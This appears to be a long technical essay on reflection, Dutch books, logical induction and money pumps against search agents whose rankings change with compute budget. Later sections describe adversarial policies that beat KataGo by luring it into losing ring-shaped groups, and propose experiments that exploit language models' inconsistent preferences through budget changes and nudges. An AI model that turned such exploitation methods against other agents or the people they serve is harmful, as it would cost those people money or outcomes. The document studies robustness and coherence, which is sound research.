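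Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss 0, and that the sacrifice Y either wins by force or loses. The agent gives each a probability of one half, so it values Y at 0.50. If the win exists, a longer search has a 60 percent chance of finding it. The search therefore finds a win with probability 0.30, and Y's estimate rises to 1. If the search finds nothing, that is evidence that there is no win, and by Bayes' theorem the estimate should fall to 0.20 / 0.70, or 0.286. The average is

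0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.286 = 0.50

so the agent satisfies reflection.

Now suppose that the quiet move X has a known value of 0.55. The agent prefers X, but sees a 30 percent chance that a longer search would make it prefer Y. If X were worth 0.45 instead, the agent would prefer Y now and see a 70 percent chance that a longer search would make it switch to X. It can still coherently play Y, because the search would probably lower its estimate of Y's value by a moderate amount but might raise it by a lot.

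Reflection does limit how likely a reversal can be. If one move leads another by d on this scale, the agent can give a reversal a probability of at most 1 − d, because the lead after the search can't exceed 1 and its expected value must be d. For example, an agent that scores one move 0.9 above another can give a reversal a probability of at most 10 percent.

Reflection requires the average change in an agent's estimate to be zero, given what the agent already knows. A test that ignores this condition can mistake good estimates for a violation. In the experiment described earlier, scores tended to rise with depth in won positions and fall in lost ones. Good estimates will show the same pattern if an experimenter sorts positions by their true result. In the example, Y's later estimate averages 0.71 if the win exists and 0.286 if it doesn't, although the agent satisfies reflection. The pattern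 is a violation only if the program could have told from the shallow search which positions were won. The checks by Fluri and colleagues don't test reflection either, because they count how often Leela's scores differ by a given amount, in either direction.

### Drift that a planner could predict

An engine might score a move at 0.30 pawns at every even depth and 0.45 at every odd depth, because of the odd-even effect. If these scores are its estimates, it violates reflection at every depth. At depth 8 it could predict the rise to 0.45, and at depth 9 the fall back to 0.30. Converting pawns to winning chances wouldn't help, since the estimates would still rise and fall by predictable amounts.

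A programmer can fix this by treating the score as evidence for an estimate rather than as the estimate itself. Adding 0.075 at even depths and subtracting it at odd ones gives 0.375 at every depth, much as Coulom's bonus for the player to move did. But a constant estimate of 0.30 or 0.45 would also satisfy reflection. Suppose a rival move scores 0.40 at every depth. The uncorrected engine alternates between the two moves, while a corrected one always picks the rival if its estimate is 0.375 and never does if its estimate is 0.45. Reflection rules out the alternation, but finding out which move is better takes other evidence, such as the results of games.

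MCTS averages drift for a different reason: they include exploratory simulations of inferior moves. Suppose that after move Y the planner can choose between a continuation worth 0.60 and one worth 0.20. If 30 of the first 100 simulations through Y try the worse continuation, Y's average is 0.48. If only 3 percent of the first 10,000 do, the average is 0.588. Move X, worth 0.50 with no choices to follow, therefore ranks above Y at the small budget and below it at the large one. The planner learned nothing new about either continuation in between, and anyone who knew how it divides its simulations could have predicted the reversal. In positions where the opponent chooses, the average drifts down instead of up.

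The planner could instead value Y by its best continuation, which would give 0.60 from the start. But with noisy scores, the optimizer's curse makes this estimate too high on average, so it tends to fall as the search continues. To satisfy reflection, the planner would have to correct for both this upward bias in the maximum and the downward bias that exploration causes in the average.

### Why thinking helps even without drift

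Return to the agent that values X at 0.55 and Y at 0.50. After the longer search it will play Y if it has found the win, and X otherwise. It therefore expects a score of

0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.685

This is 0.135 more than it can expect from moving now, although neither move's estimate should change on average. The gain is the value of the computation before subtracting anything for the resources it uses. After the search, the higher of the two estimates is at least as high as X's, so its average is at least the average of X's estimate. By reflection, that average equals X's present estimate. The same is true of Y. Leaving aside the resources used, the agent should therefore never expect a search to make its best option worse, and should expect an improvement whenever the search might change its choice for the better.

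This increase differs from the optimizer's curse. If all the estimates satisfy reflection, the agent has no reason to expect further search to lower the score of the move it chose.

The difference matters for the score that an engine reports for a whole position, which is usually the score of its best move. In the example, the engine would report 0.55 and expect to report 0.685 after the longer search. A perfect player would score 1 if the win exists and 0.55 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.775, so 0.55 is too low as an estimate of the position's value under perfect play. It is the right estimate of the result of moving immediately, but 0.685 is then an estimate of the result of moving after more search, and reflection doesn't require the two to match. A position's score can therefore rise predictably at the planner's own turns while the planner's estimates for the individual moves are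 coherent.

### The betting argument for reflection

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that a person finds acceptable one at a time but that together lose money whatever happens. Zollman and Dorst (2024) use one in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* to show what is wrong with violating reflection. An agent gives a coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads. It knows that it will become certain of heads if the coin lands heads but will stay at 50 percent if it lands tails. Its expected future probability of heads is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 rather than its current 0.5, so it violates reflection.

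The agent will buy or sell, at a price equal to its probability, a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. Today a bookie buys one ticket for $0.50. Tomorrow the bookie looks at the agent's new price. If it is $1, the bookie does nothing. If it is still $0.50, the bookie sells the agent two tickets. The agent's gains and losses are:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of one ticket today | +$0.50 | +$0.50 |
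| Purchase of two tickets tomorrow | none | −$1.00 |
| Payment on the ticket it sold | −$1.00 | none |
| Total | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |

A search program would make the same mistake if it raised its estimate for Y to 1 after finding a win but left it at 0.50 after a thorough search found none.

Zollman and Dorst require the bookie to have the same evidence and cognitive limits as the agent, so that the agent could have foreseen its loss. A grandmaster who wins money from a weak chess program by seeing further ahead has not shown that the program is incoherent. In the coin example, the bookie relies only on the agent's price and on habits that the agent knows it has.

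Critics of the argument object that it assumes agents know their own probabilities. Suppose the agent does not. After tails, it gives heads a probability of 50 percent but can't tell that it does. If it could, it would realise that heads would have made it certain, and infer that the coin landed tails. Whether a bookie can exploit this agent depends on how the betting works:

- If the agent has to post prices, it can see its own price of $0.50 and infer tails. It then avoids the loss, but it also stops violating reflection.
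- If the bookie proposes the bets, it can buy ten tickets for $5 today and offer to sell one back for $0.99 tomorrow. A refusal shows that the coin landed tails, and the bookie then sells the agent twenty tickets for $10. An agent that learns nothing from its own refusal loses $4.99 after heads and $5 after tails.
- If the bookie has to fix both days' offers in advance, no set of offers guarantees a profit.

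By contrast, an agent that always knows its own probabilities and still violates reflection can lose money for certain under all three arrangements. Zollman and Dorst conclude that violations can last only if something prevents the agent from inferring its probabilities from its actions. They don't decide which betting arrangement is the right test of coherence.

They also distinguish reflection from a weaker condition called *value*. An agent values its later probabilities if it would let its later self make any decision on its behalf. The agent that doesn't know its own probabilities meets this condition, because tomorrow it will be either certain of the truth or no worse informed than today. It could satisfy reflection by ignoring the coin when it lands heads, but would then make worse decisions. So an agent may have good reason to leave a choice to a longer search even if its estimates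 violate reflection.

This objection probably applies to few search programs, since a program can store its scores and read them exactly. Zollman and Dorst discuss a model from cognitive science in which a person has an underlying probability but acts on a random sample drawn from it. If the underlying probability is 54 percent and the sample has 100 draws, the sampled figure has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so one action reveals little about the underlying probability. Zollman and Dorst leave open how to define a Dutch book for such a person. The closest parallel among search programs is a planner that uses random playouts. But the average of its playouts is the only estimate the planner has, and it can account for how noisy that average is.

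Bets on logical questions raise another difficulty, because some of these questions may never be settled. No feasible search will show whether White can force a win from the starting position in chess. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.30 to White being able to force a win and 0.50 to White being unable to. One of the two must be true, so a bookie would normally buy a $1 ticket on each from the agent for $0.80 in total and collect $1. If the question is never settled, the bookie collects nothing. If the probabilities were 0.60 and 0.60, the bookie could sell the agent both tickets for $1.20 and never pay out more than $1. So when a question may never be settled, the betting argument shows only that the two probabilities must not add up to more than 1. A predictable change in price is still exploitable, because the bookie can buy at one price and sell at the other without waiting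 for an answer.

### Logical induction

The same-limits rule suggests requiring only that no bookie with limited computing power can exploit the agent. Garrabrant and colleagues turned this idea into a precise criterion. They imagine a reasoner that sets a price between 0 and 1 for every statement in a formal language and revises its prices each day. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. A separate *deductive process* slowly publishes proven theorems.

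A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling based on the date and all the prices so far. Its computing time on day n may grow no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n². A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no such trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of a statement is $0.30 on even days and $0.45 on odd days. A trader that buys a share every even day and sells it the next day makes $0.15 each time, or $75 in 1,000 days, and never risks more than $0.30. The profits would continue for as long as the pattern did, so a logical inductor's prices can't follow it forever.

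The amount a trader buys or sells must change continuously with the price, so a trader can't buy at every price below $0.50 and abruptly switch to selling at $0.50. Without this rule, traders could profit at any price from the statement "this statement's price today is below $0.50" by buying it below $0.50, when it is true, and selling it at any other price, when it is false. With the rule, a logical inductor's prices for a series of such statements converge to $0.50.

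Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists. For any trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades. Their algorithm merges more and more traders into one and sets prices that leave the combined trader with nothing to gain. The resulting reasoner avoids the problem of the remote digit of π. If no efficient method predicts the digits, it learns to give "the nth digit is a 7" a probability of about 10 percent for large n, without first computing the digit.

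A logical inductor also satisfies a version of reflection. Let X_n be the nth in an efficiently generated series of unknown quantities between 0 and 1, and let f(n) be a day later than n. Then

E_n(X_n) ≈ E_n(E_f(n)(X_n))

The left-hand side is the reasoner's estimate on day n, and the right-hand side is the estimate it expects to have on day f(n). The symbol ≈ means that their difference shrinks to zero as n grows. The days correspond to compute budgets, since the reasoner has more computing time on each new day.

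This guarantees very little for a planner with a finite budget. A logical inductor would still meet the criterion if its prices for the first million days were arbitrary numbers, because a trader can make only a limited profit in that time. The criterion therefore rules out no set of estimates at any particular budget. It would allow the price above to alternate for 1,000 days or any other finite period. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as impractical and its convergence bounds as poor.

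The algorithm also doesn't select what to think about, whereas a planner's main task is to choose which positions to examine next. It doesn't specify how much computing power the traders should have either. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), which presents the same criterion as a partial solution, notes that the polynomial limit on traders is not crucial to the definition. A stricter limit allows a faster reasoner, but one that misses more patterns.

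A programmer can still borrow the idea by listing a few simple patterns that might predict changes in a planner's estimates, such as whether the depth is odd or even, or what share of simulations went to inferior moves. If the programmer records an engine's scores at depths 8 and 9 in 10,000 unrelated positions, and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.3 pawns, the average change has a standard error of 0.003 pawns. A drift of 0.15 pawns would then be easy to detect and subtract. The corrected engine would satisfy reflection with respect to the listed patterns, but an observer with more computing power or a better list might still be able to predict which way its estimates will move.

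## Can budget-dependent reversals be turned into a money pump?

A trader could make money from an agent whose ranking depends on its budget by changing the budget between offers. The agent has to hold something it can swap, so chess moves won't do, since nobody can return a move after playing it. Suppose instead that the agent holds a ticket that pays the result of a chess game, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Tickets X and Y are for games that start from different positions. With a low budget, the agent values X at 0.03 more than Y, and with a high budget it values Y at 0.04 more than X. The trader sets the budget and charges 0.01 for each swap:

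| Step | Budget | Agent gives up | Agent gets | Gain after the fee, by its own estimate | Total fees paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Y | X | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 2 | High | X | Y | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 3 | Low | Y | X | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 4 | High | X | Y | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The agent starts and ends with Y but has paid 0.04, although its own estimates add up to a gain of 0.10. Each two-swap cycle costs it 0.02, so after 50 cycles it has paid 1.00, the most a ticket can pay.

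The trader could also charge more. The agent accepts any fee below 0.03 at the low budget and any fee below 0.04 at the high one, so the trader can take up to just under 0.07 per cycle. Economists use a similar sum to measure how inconsistent a consumer is. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) gives an example in which a consumer spends 11 on one bundle of goods when a second bundle would have cost 8. After prices change, the consumer spends 9 on the second bundle when the first would have cost 7. A trader who bought each bundle at its lower price and sold it to the consumer at the price the consumer paid would spend 15 and receive 20. The profit of 5 is the sum of what the consumer would have saved by choosing the other bundle each time, 3 and then 2.

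### What the trader needs

The pump works only if several things are true at once:

- The trader controls the agent's budget, or at least knows it. A trader who knows that the agent thinks less when its computer is busy can time the offers accordingly. An agent that decides for itself when to stop thinking is harder to time.
- The trader offers swaps in both directions, and so has to be willing to hold either ticket.
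- The agent returns to the low budget without the result of its longer search. If it remembers that result, it has a reason to refuse step 3.
- The fee is smaller than both of the agent's margins, and larger than whatever the trader spends on making the agent think.

A small enough fee may not exist. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* makes this objection to money pumps in general. If the smallest coin is worth 0.05, the trader can't charge it for either swap. The trader could charge the coin with probability one fifth, which costs the agent 0.01 on average. But for extremely small margins, there may be no physical way to generate a small enough probability.

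An owner who runs several copies of an agent can lose money even if no copy forgets anything. Suppose a low-budget copy holds ticket Y and a high-budget copy holds ticket X. The trader swaps their tickets and charges each copy 0.01. The owner still has one X and one Y but has lost 0.02. The trader doesn't have to change either copy's budget, but can do this only once for each pair of tickets.

A single swap after longer thought is not a money pump. If the agent holds X, thinks for longer and pays 0.01 to swap it for Y, it has some reason to think Y is the better ticket. If the longer search is right, the swap corrects an earlier mistake: the agent gains 0.03, and the trader, who now holds X, loses the same amount.

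The agent loses 0.02 over the cycle whether we use the high-budget or the low-budget estimates. By the high-budget estimates, it loses 0.05 in step 1 and gains 0.03 in step 2. By the low-budget estimates, it gains 0.02 in step 1 and loses 0.04 in step 2. We can therefore tell that the agent has lost money without knowing which search is right.

### Random searches lose money too

The trader can make money without changing the budget if the agent's searches are random. Suppose the two tickets are worth the same and the agent runs a fresh search for every offer. The difference between its two estimates averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The agent swaps whenever the other ticket looks better by more than the fee of 0.01, which happens 42 percent of the time. Over 1,000 offers, it makes about 420 swaps and loses about 4.2 in fees.

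A programmer can reduce this loss with a *switching margin*, an amount by which the other ticket must look better after the fee:

| Switching margin | Chance of swapping equal tickets | Loss per 1,000 offers | Chance of accepting a ticket worth 0.05 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 4.2 | 79% |
| 0.05 | 12% | 1.2 | 42% |
| 0.10 | 1.4% | 0.14 | 12% |
| 0.15 | 0.07% | 0.007 | 1.4% |

A margin of 0.15 almost eliminates the loss, but it also makes the agent refuse nearly every small improvement. Accepting a ticket worth 0.05 more would gain the agent 0.04 after the fee. The agent gains an average of 0.032 from each such offer without a margin, and less than 0.001 with the margin of 0.15. If more than about 12 percent of offers are improvements of this size and the rest are for equal tickets, the agent does better without the margin.

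A trader who knows the size of the noise can set the fee accordingly. Against an agent with no margin, the most profitable fee is about 0.038. The agent then swaps less often, 23 percent of the time, but loses 8.5 per 1,000 offers. With a margin of 0.15, even the trader's best fee brings in only about 0.007.

The agent can also average the results of all its searches so far. The error in its estimate then shrinks with each offer, and the agent soon stops swapping. It makes fewer than 25 swaps on average, however many offers it receives, so its expected loss stays below 0.25. This assumes that the errors of different searches are independent.

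### Remembering and hesitating

Memory stops the budget pump for the same reason. An agent that still has the result of its long search at step 3 knows that Y looked better after more thought, and it can refuse to give Y up. Tree reuse keeps some of these results automatically, although decay can weaken them and a full transposition table can lose them. The agent could also use the rule that chess engines apply to stored scores, and replace an old result only if the new search was at least as long.

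A longer search can give a worse answer than a shorter one, as lookahead pathology shows. But the agent would also avoid the money pump if it always trusted its shorter search. Any fixed rule for resolving the disagreement would stop the losses, but the agent needs the right rule to choose the better ticket.

A switching margin stops the budget pump if it is at least as large as the smaller of the two advantages, because the cycle needs both swaps. With a margin of 0.03, the agent refuses to trade Y for X at the low budget, whatever the fee. At the high budget, it still trades X for Y if the fee is below 0.01. A trader could look for other pairs of tickets with larger advantages in both directions, so one margin may not cover every pair.

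David MacIver defends both remedies for people in *Against Dutch Book Arguments*, a 2016 blog post. He points out that choosing between two things you don't have is different from giving up one that you do have. You know how the thing you have works, so it can be reasonable to ask for more before you exchange it. An agent could therefore have cyclic preferences when choosing but not when swapping. He also notes that people remember earlier trades, so they can stop once they notice they are trading in a circle.

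### Foresight and the standard of proof

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* sets a stricter standard for a pump meant to show irrationality. The agent must know every offer in advance, and the exploiter may not use information the agent lacks. The agent's preferences must also stay the same throughout, so that the loss can come only from their structure.

The dean's offers to the new professor don't meet this standard. The professor prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A, but if they know about all three trades, they can reason backwards from the last one. They would pay to exchange B for A at the end, so accepting B at the second offer means getting A and paying for it. The professor prefers C to that, so they stop trading after the first exchange and keep C.

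Gustafsson shows that a different series of offers still works. The professor again starts with A. The dean first offers to let the professor pay $20 to keep A and end the meeting. If the professor refuses, the dean offers B in exchange for A, and if the professor refuses again, C in exchange for A. Reasoning backwards, the professor would take C at the last offer. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the professor would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A minus $20 and B. If the professor prefers A minus $20 to B, they pay $20 for a contract they could have kept by refusing every offer.

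The budget pump fails the standard because the agent's ranking changes between offers. If we tell the agent everything, including that its longer search will favour Y by 0.04, and it trusts that search, it will stop valuing X above Y before running it. If we tell it only that a longer search is coming, it can keep its ticket until then and pay at most one fee, provided the trader will still make the offer.

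Foresight can hurt an agent that doesn't trust its later search. Suppose the agent holds X with a low budget and expects to swap X for Y after thinking longer. If it sees this as a change of taste, it will pay 0.01 now to block the swap. It could keep X for free by refusing the later offer, but it doesn't expect to refuse. An agent that treats the later ranking as better information wouldn't pay, because it would want to follow that ranking. Whether foresight protects the agent therefore depends on whether its estimates satisfy reflection, or whether it at least considers the later search worth following.

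### Sticking to a plan

An agent might also avoid the pump by deciding in advance to refuse every offer and then keeping to that plan. Philosophers call this *resolute choice*. Gustafsson examines six versions of it and finds none of them convincing as a reply to money-pump arguments:

- If the agent follows its plan while preferring to abandon it, it acts against its own preferences, which he considers irrational.
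- If adopting the plan changes its preferences, it escapes only by giving up the original ones, which suggests that there was something wrong with them.
- If adopting the plan makes it unable to deviate, it has an extra option that the original problem didn't include. An exploiter could make that option too expensive to use.
- If it has a higher-order preference for keeping to plans, that preference should already be part of its overall preferences.
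- If it cares about keeping to the plan for its own sake, it cares about a past decision whose reasons may no longer apply.
- If it follows the plan only when it doesn't prefer to deviate, it can still lose money to the three offers above, because the professor does prefer to deviate.

These objections are about whether the agent's preferences are rational. A programmer who only wants to stop the losses can do so by writing a rule that blocks certain swaps.

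The complaint about past decisions is also weaker for a search-based agent. Suppose the agent ends a long search with the plan to keep Y. When its budget falls, the reason for the plan still applies, because the tickets haven't changed and the longer search still favours Y. The plan stores the result of that search in a single instruction, which the agent can follow on the smaller budget.

### Does the threat of exploitation make agents coherent?

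Some writers on AI take money pumps as a reason to expect that advanced AI systems will act as if they maximised expected utility, since any other agent would waste resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of someone whose preferences among several cities form a circle, and who therefore keeps paying for taxis from one to the next. Any consistent ranking of the cities would prevent this, so the argument doesn't favour one over another. Yudkowsky presents the argument as one of a large family of *coherence theorems*.

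In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley defines a coherence theorem as one stating that an agent is liable to choose a strategy worse than another available one unless the agent can be represented as maximising expected utility. He argues that no such theorem exists. The well-known theorems prove that preferences satisfying certain axioms have an expected utility representation. They don't establish whether violating those axioms leads to losses.

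Thornley's main counterexample is an agent with incomplete preferences. Suppose it ranks neither A nor B above the other, and that taking a dollar away from A doesn't change this. It might trade A for B, and then B for A minus a dollar. Thornley's agent avoids this by never choosing anything it ranks below an option it has turned down. After trading A for B, it refuses A minus a dollar. It never has to act against a strict preference, because it doesn't rank B below A minus a dollar.

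Gustafsson agrees that a trader can't rely on these two offers, because the agent might keep B. But he constructs a longer series in which a cautious agent with incomplete preferences has to pay at the first step. He would also reject Thornley's rule as a requirement of rationality. A is no longer available by the second offer, and he argues that only the remaining options should matter. Thornley's rule makes the choice depend on the past, so they disagree about whether a rational agent may choose that way.

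Thornley's rule would stop the budget pump after one swap, but it works badly for an agent whose estimates improve. Suppose the agent starts with Y and pays 0.01 to swap it for X at the low budget. A longer search then shows that Y is worth 0.04 more than X. Taking Y back would leave the agent with Y minus 0.01, which is worse than the Y it gave up, so the rule makes it refuse even a free exchange. The agent loses 0.01 and keeps the ticket it rated lower after the longer search. The rule would need an exception for new information, including the results of longer searches, but the trader could exploit that exception unless the agent also remembered those results.

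One commenter on Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* replies that the theorems do exist and that Thornley would have to make a stronger case against completeness. Another rejects his definition of a coherence theorem, and would count any result showing that an agent must have some kind of consistency if it avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour. On this looser definition, the argument about taxis is a coherence theorem, but it supports only the kind of consistency that prevents the losses in question. The ticket trader therefore only has to avoid trading in circles, which it can do without having the same ranking at every budget.

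In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales reaches a conclusion similar to Thornley's, arguing that an agent can avoid exploitation without acting as if it maximised expected utility. Grace argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that coherence arguments imply a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, which is a weaker claim than the one Thornley attacks. The ticket agent could come under such pressure if it, or its programmer, noticed the missing money. But the easiest response might be to store its results, which would remove the loss without changing how it ranks anything in a new search.

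The strength of this pressure depends on how often agents meet traders like this one. MacIver compares the threat of money pumps to the possibility of being attacked, which is a poor reason never to go outside. Most people who ask about your preferences aren't trying to exploit you, and making all your preferences consistent can take an enormous amount of computation. Gustafsson considers the rarity of money pumps irrelevant, because he thinks whether preferences are rational shouldn't depend on luck. But if running every search at the high budget costs a programmer more than the agent would lose to the pump, it makes sense to accept the risk or use a cheaper defence.

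### Weak opponents that beat strong Go programs

The best-documented attacks on search-based agents come from Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo, a program that combines MCTS with a neural network much as AlphaZero does. The opponent played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training took about 14 percent as much compute as KataGo's had.

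The opponent doesn't play Go well, and human amateurs can beat it. It wins by leading KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, which it then captures. KataGo typically gives itself a chance of more than 99 percent for most of the game, and often recognises the danger only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues tested how much more search helps:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
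|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware and still loses most of its games. The difference between the last two rows could be chance, since each covers only 50 games, but the overall decline is clear.

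KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. After this training, the original opponent lost all 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and it won 47 percent of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and 17.5 percent with 100,000.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was to blame. They trained new opponents against each defence:

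| Defence | Defender's visits per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row involves a different opponent, so the table doesn't rank the defences. More search greatly weakened some attacks. A separately trained opponent beat the program from the nine rounds in 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It won 91 percent of games at 512 visits but was less effective than the ring attacks against longer searches.

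The attacks on KataGo aren't money pumps, because losing a game doesn't return KataGo to where it started. They also don't require a reversal. KataGo can search with the same budget on every move, rank every position consistently and still lose, because it misjudges positions with ring-shaped groups. The opponent has learned which positions KataGo misjudges, so it also wins through better information, like the grandmaster who bets against a weak chess program.

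In the results, the opponent beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and human amateurs beat the opponent. This cycle of wins does not imply cyclic preferences, because each player may prefer winning to losing in every game.

The Go results still bear on the trader's practical problem of finding positions the agent misjudges. They show that an attacker can find such positions with a fraction of the compute used to train the agent, and that the agent may keep misjudging some of them at any practical search budget. The second finding makes a budget pump harder, since a pump needs positions where a longer search changes the agent's ranking. An agent that makes the same mistake at every budget can lose all its games, but the trader can't get it to swap back and forth by changing its budget.

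### Trading with language models

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports that Chadwick and colleagues (2025) exploited language models' inconsistent probabilities with Dutch books and their intransitive preferences with money pumps. It also reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility theory, though models complied substantially better when they used more reasoning tokens.

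Better compliance at a large budget wouldn't protect a model from a budget pump. The agent with the tickets can have a complete and transitive ranking at each of its two budgets and still lose 0.02 per cycle, because the two rankings differ. More reasoning helps against this pump only if the model reasons at length every time or remembers its conclusions.

Other researchers made no trades but measured inconsistencies that a trader might exploit. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items, and how much money would make the person indifferent to exchanging one item for another. These answers should match, but no single utility function fits them. Suppose a model values item P at $50 and item Q at $40, but considers $4 a fair payment for accepting Q instead of P. If it acted on all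 three judgments, it would buy P for $50, exchange it for Q and $4, and sell Q for $40, losing $6. The person on whose behalf the model answers would bear the loss.

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) likewise gives money pumps as a reason to test AI systems for transitivity, and tests their answers to questions. *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that no test is needed, because any system that works by predicting the next word must have intransitive preferences and so be vulnerable to a money pump. Buchanan and Foster found few cycles in the investment choices they collected, and none for some models. The argument requires only that a cycle exist somewhere, so this finding doesn't refute it, but it suggests that a trader might have to search for one. A cycle may also disappear when the trader rewords an offer, since *A Survey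 of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the results of such tests vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

To run a budget pump, a trader also needs some influence over how the model decides. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep et al., 2026) tests how models respond to default options, suggestions and highlighted information, all of which a seller could control. The budget is harder to control from outside. In the study of human biases described earlier, the experimenter set token limits directly, yet the limits had little to do with how much the models wrote. A trader could ask for a quick answer or impose a deadline, but would not know how much reasoning the model did.

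No published test seems to have changed the budget between trades, although the experiment would be simple. A researcher could give a model one of two items, alternate between short and long reasoning, and offer a swap for a small fee each time. The model would see its earlier reasoning in half of the runs. Because a model that chooses randomly would also lose money, the researcher would need control runs with only short reasoning and others with only long reasoning. Only losses greater than those in both sets of control runs would be evidence of a budget pump. If the extra losses disappeared when the model could see its earlier reasoning, memory would be enough to stop the pump.
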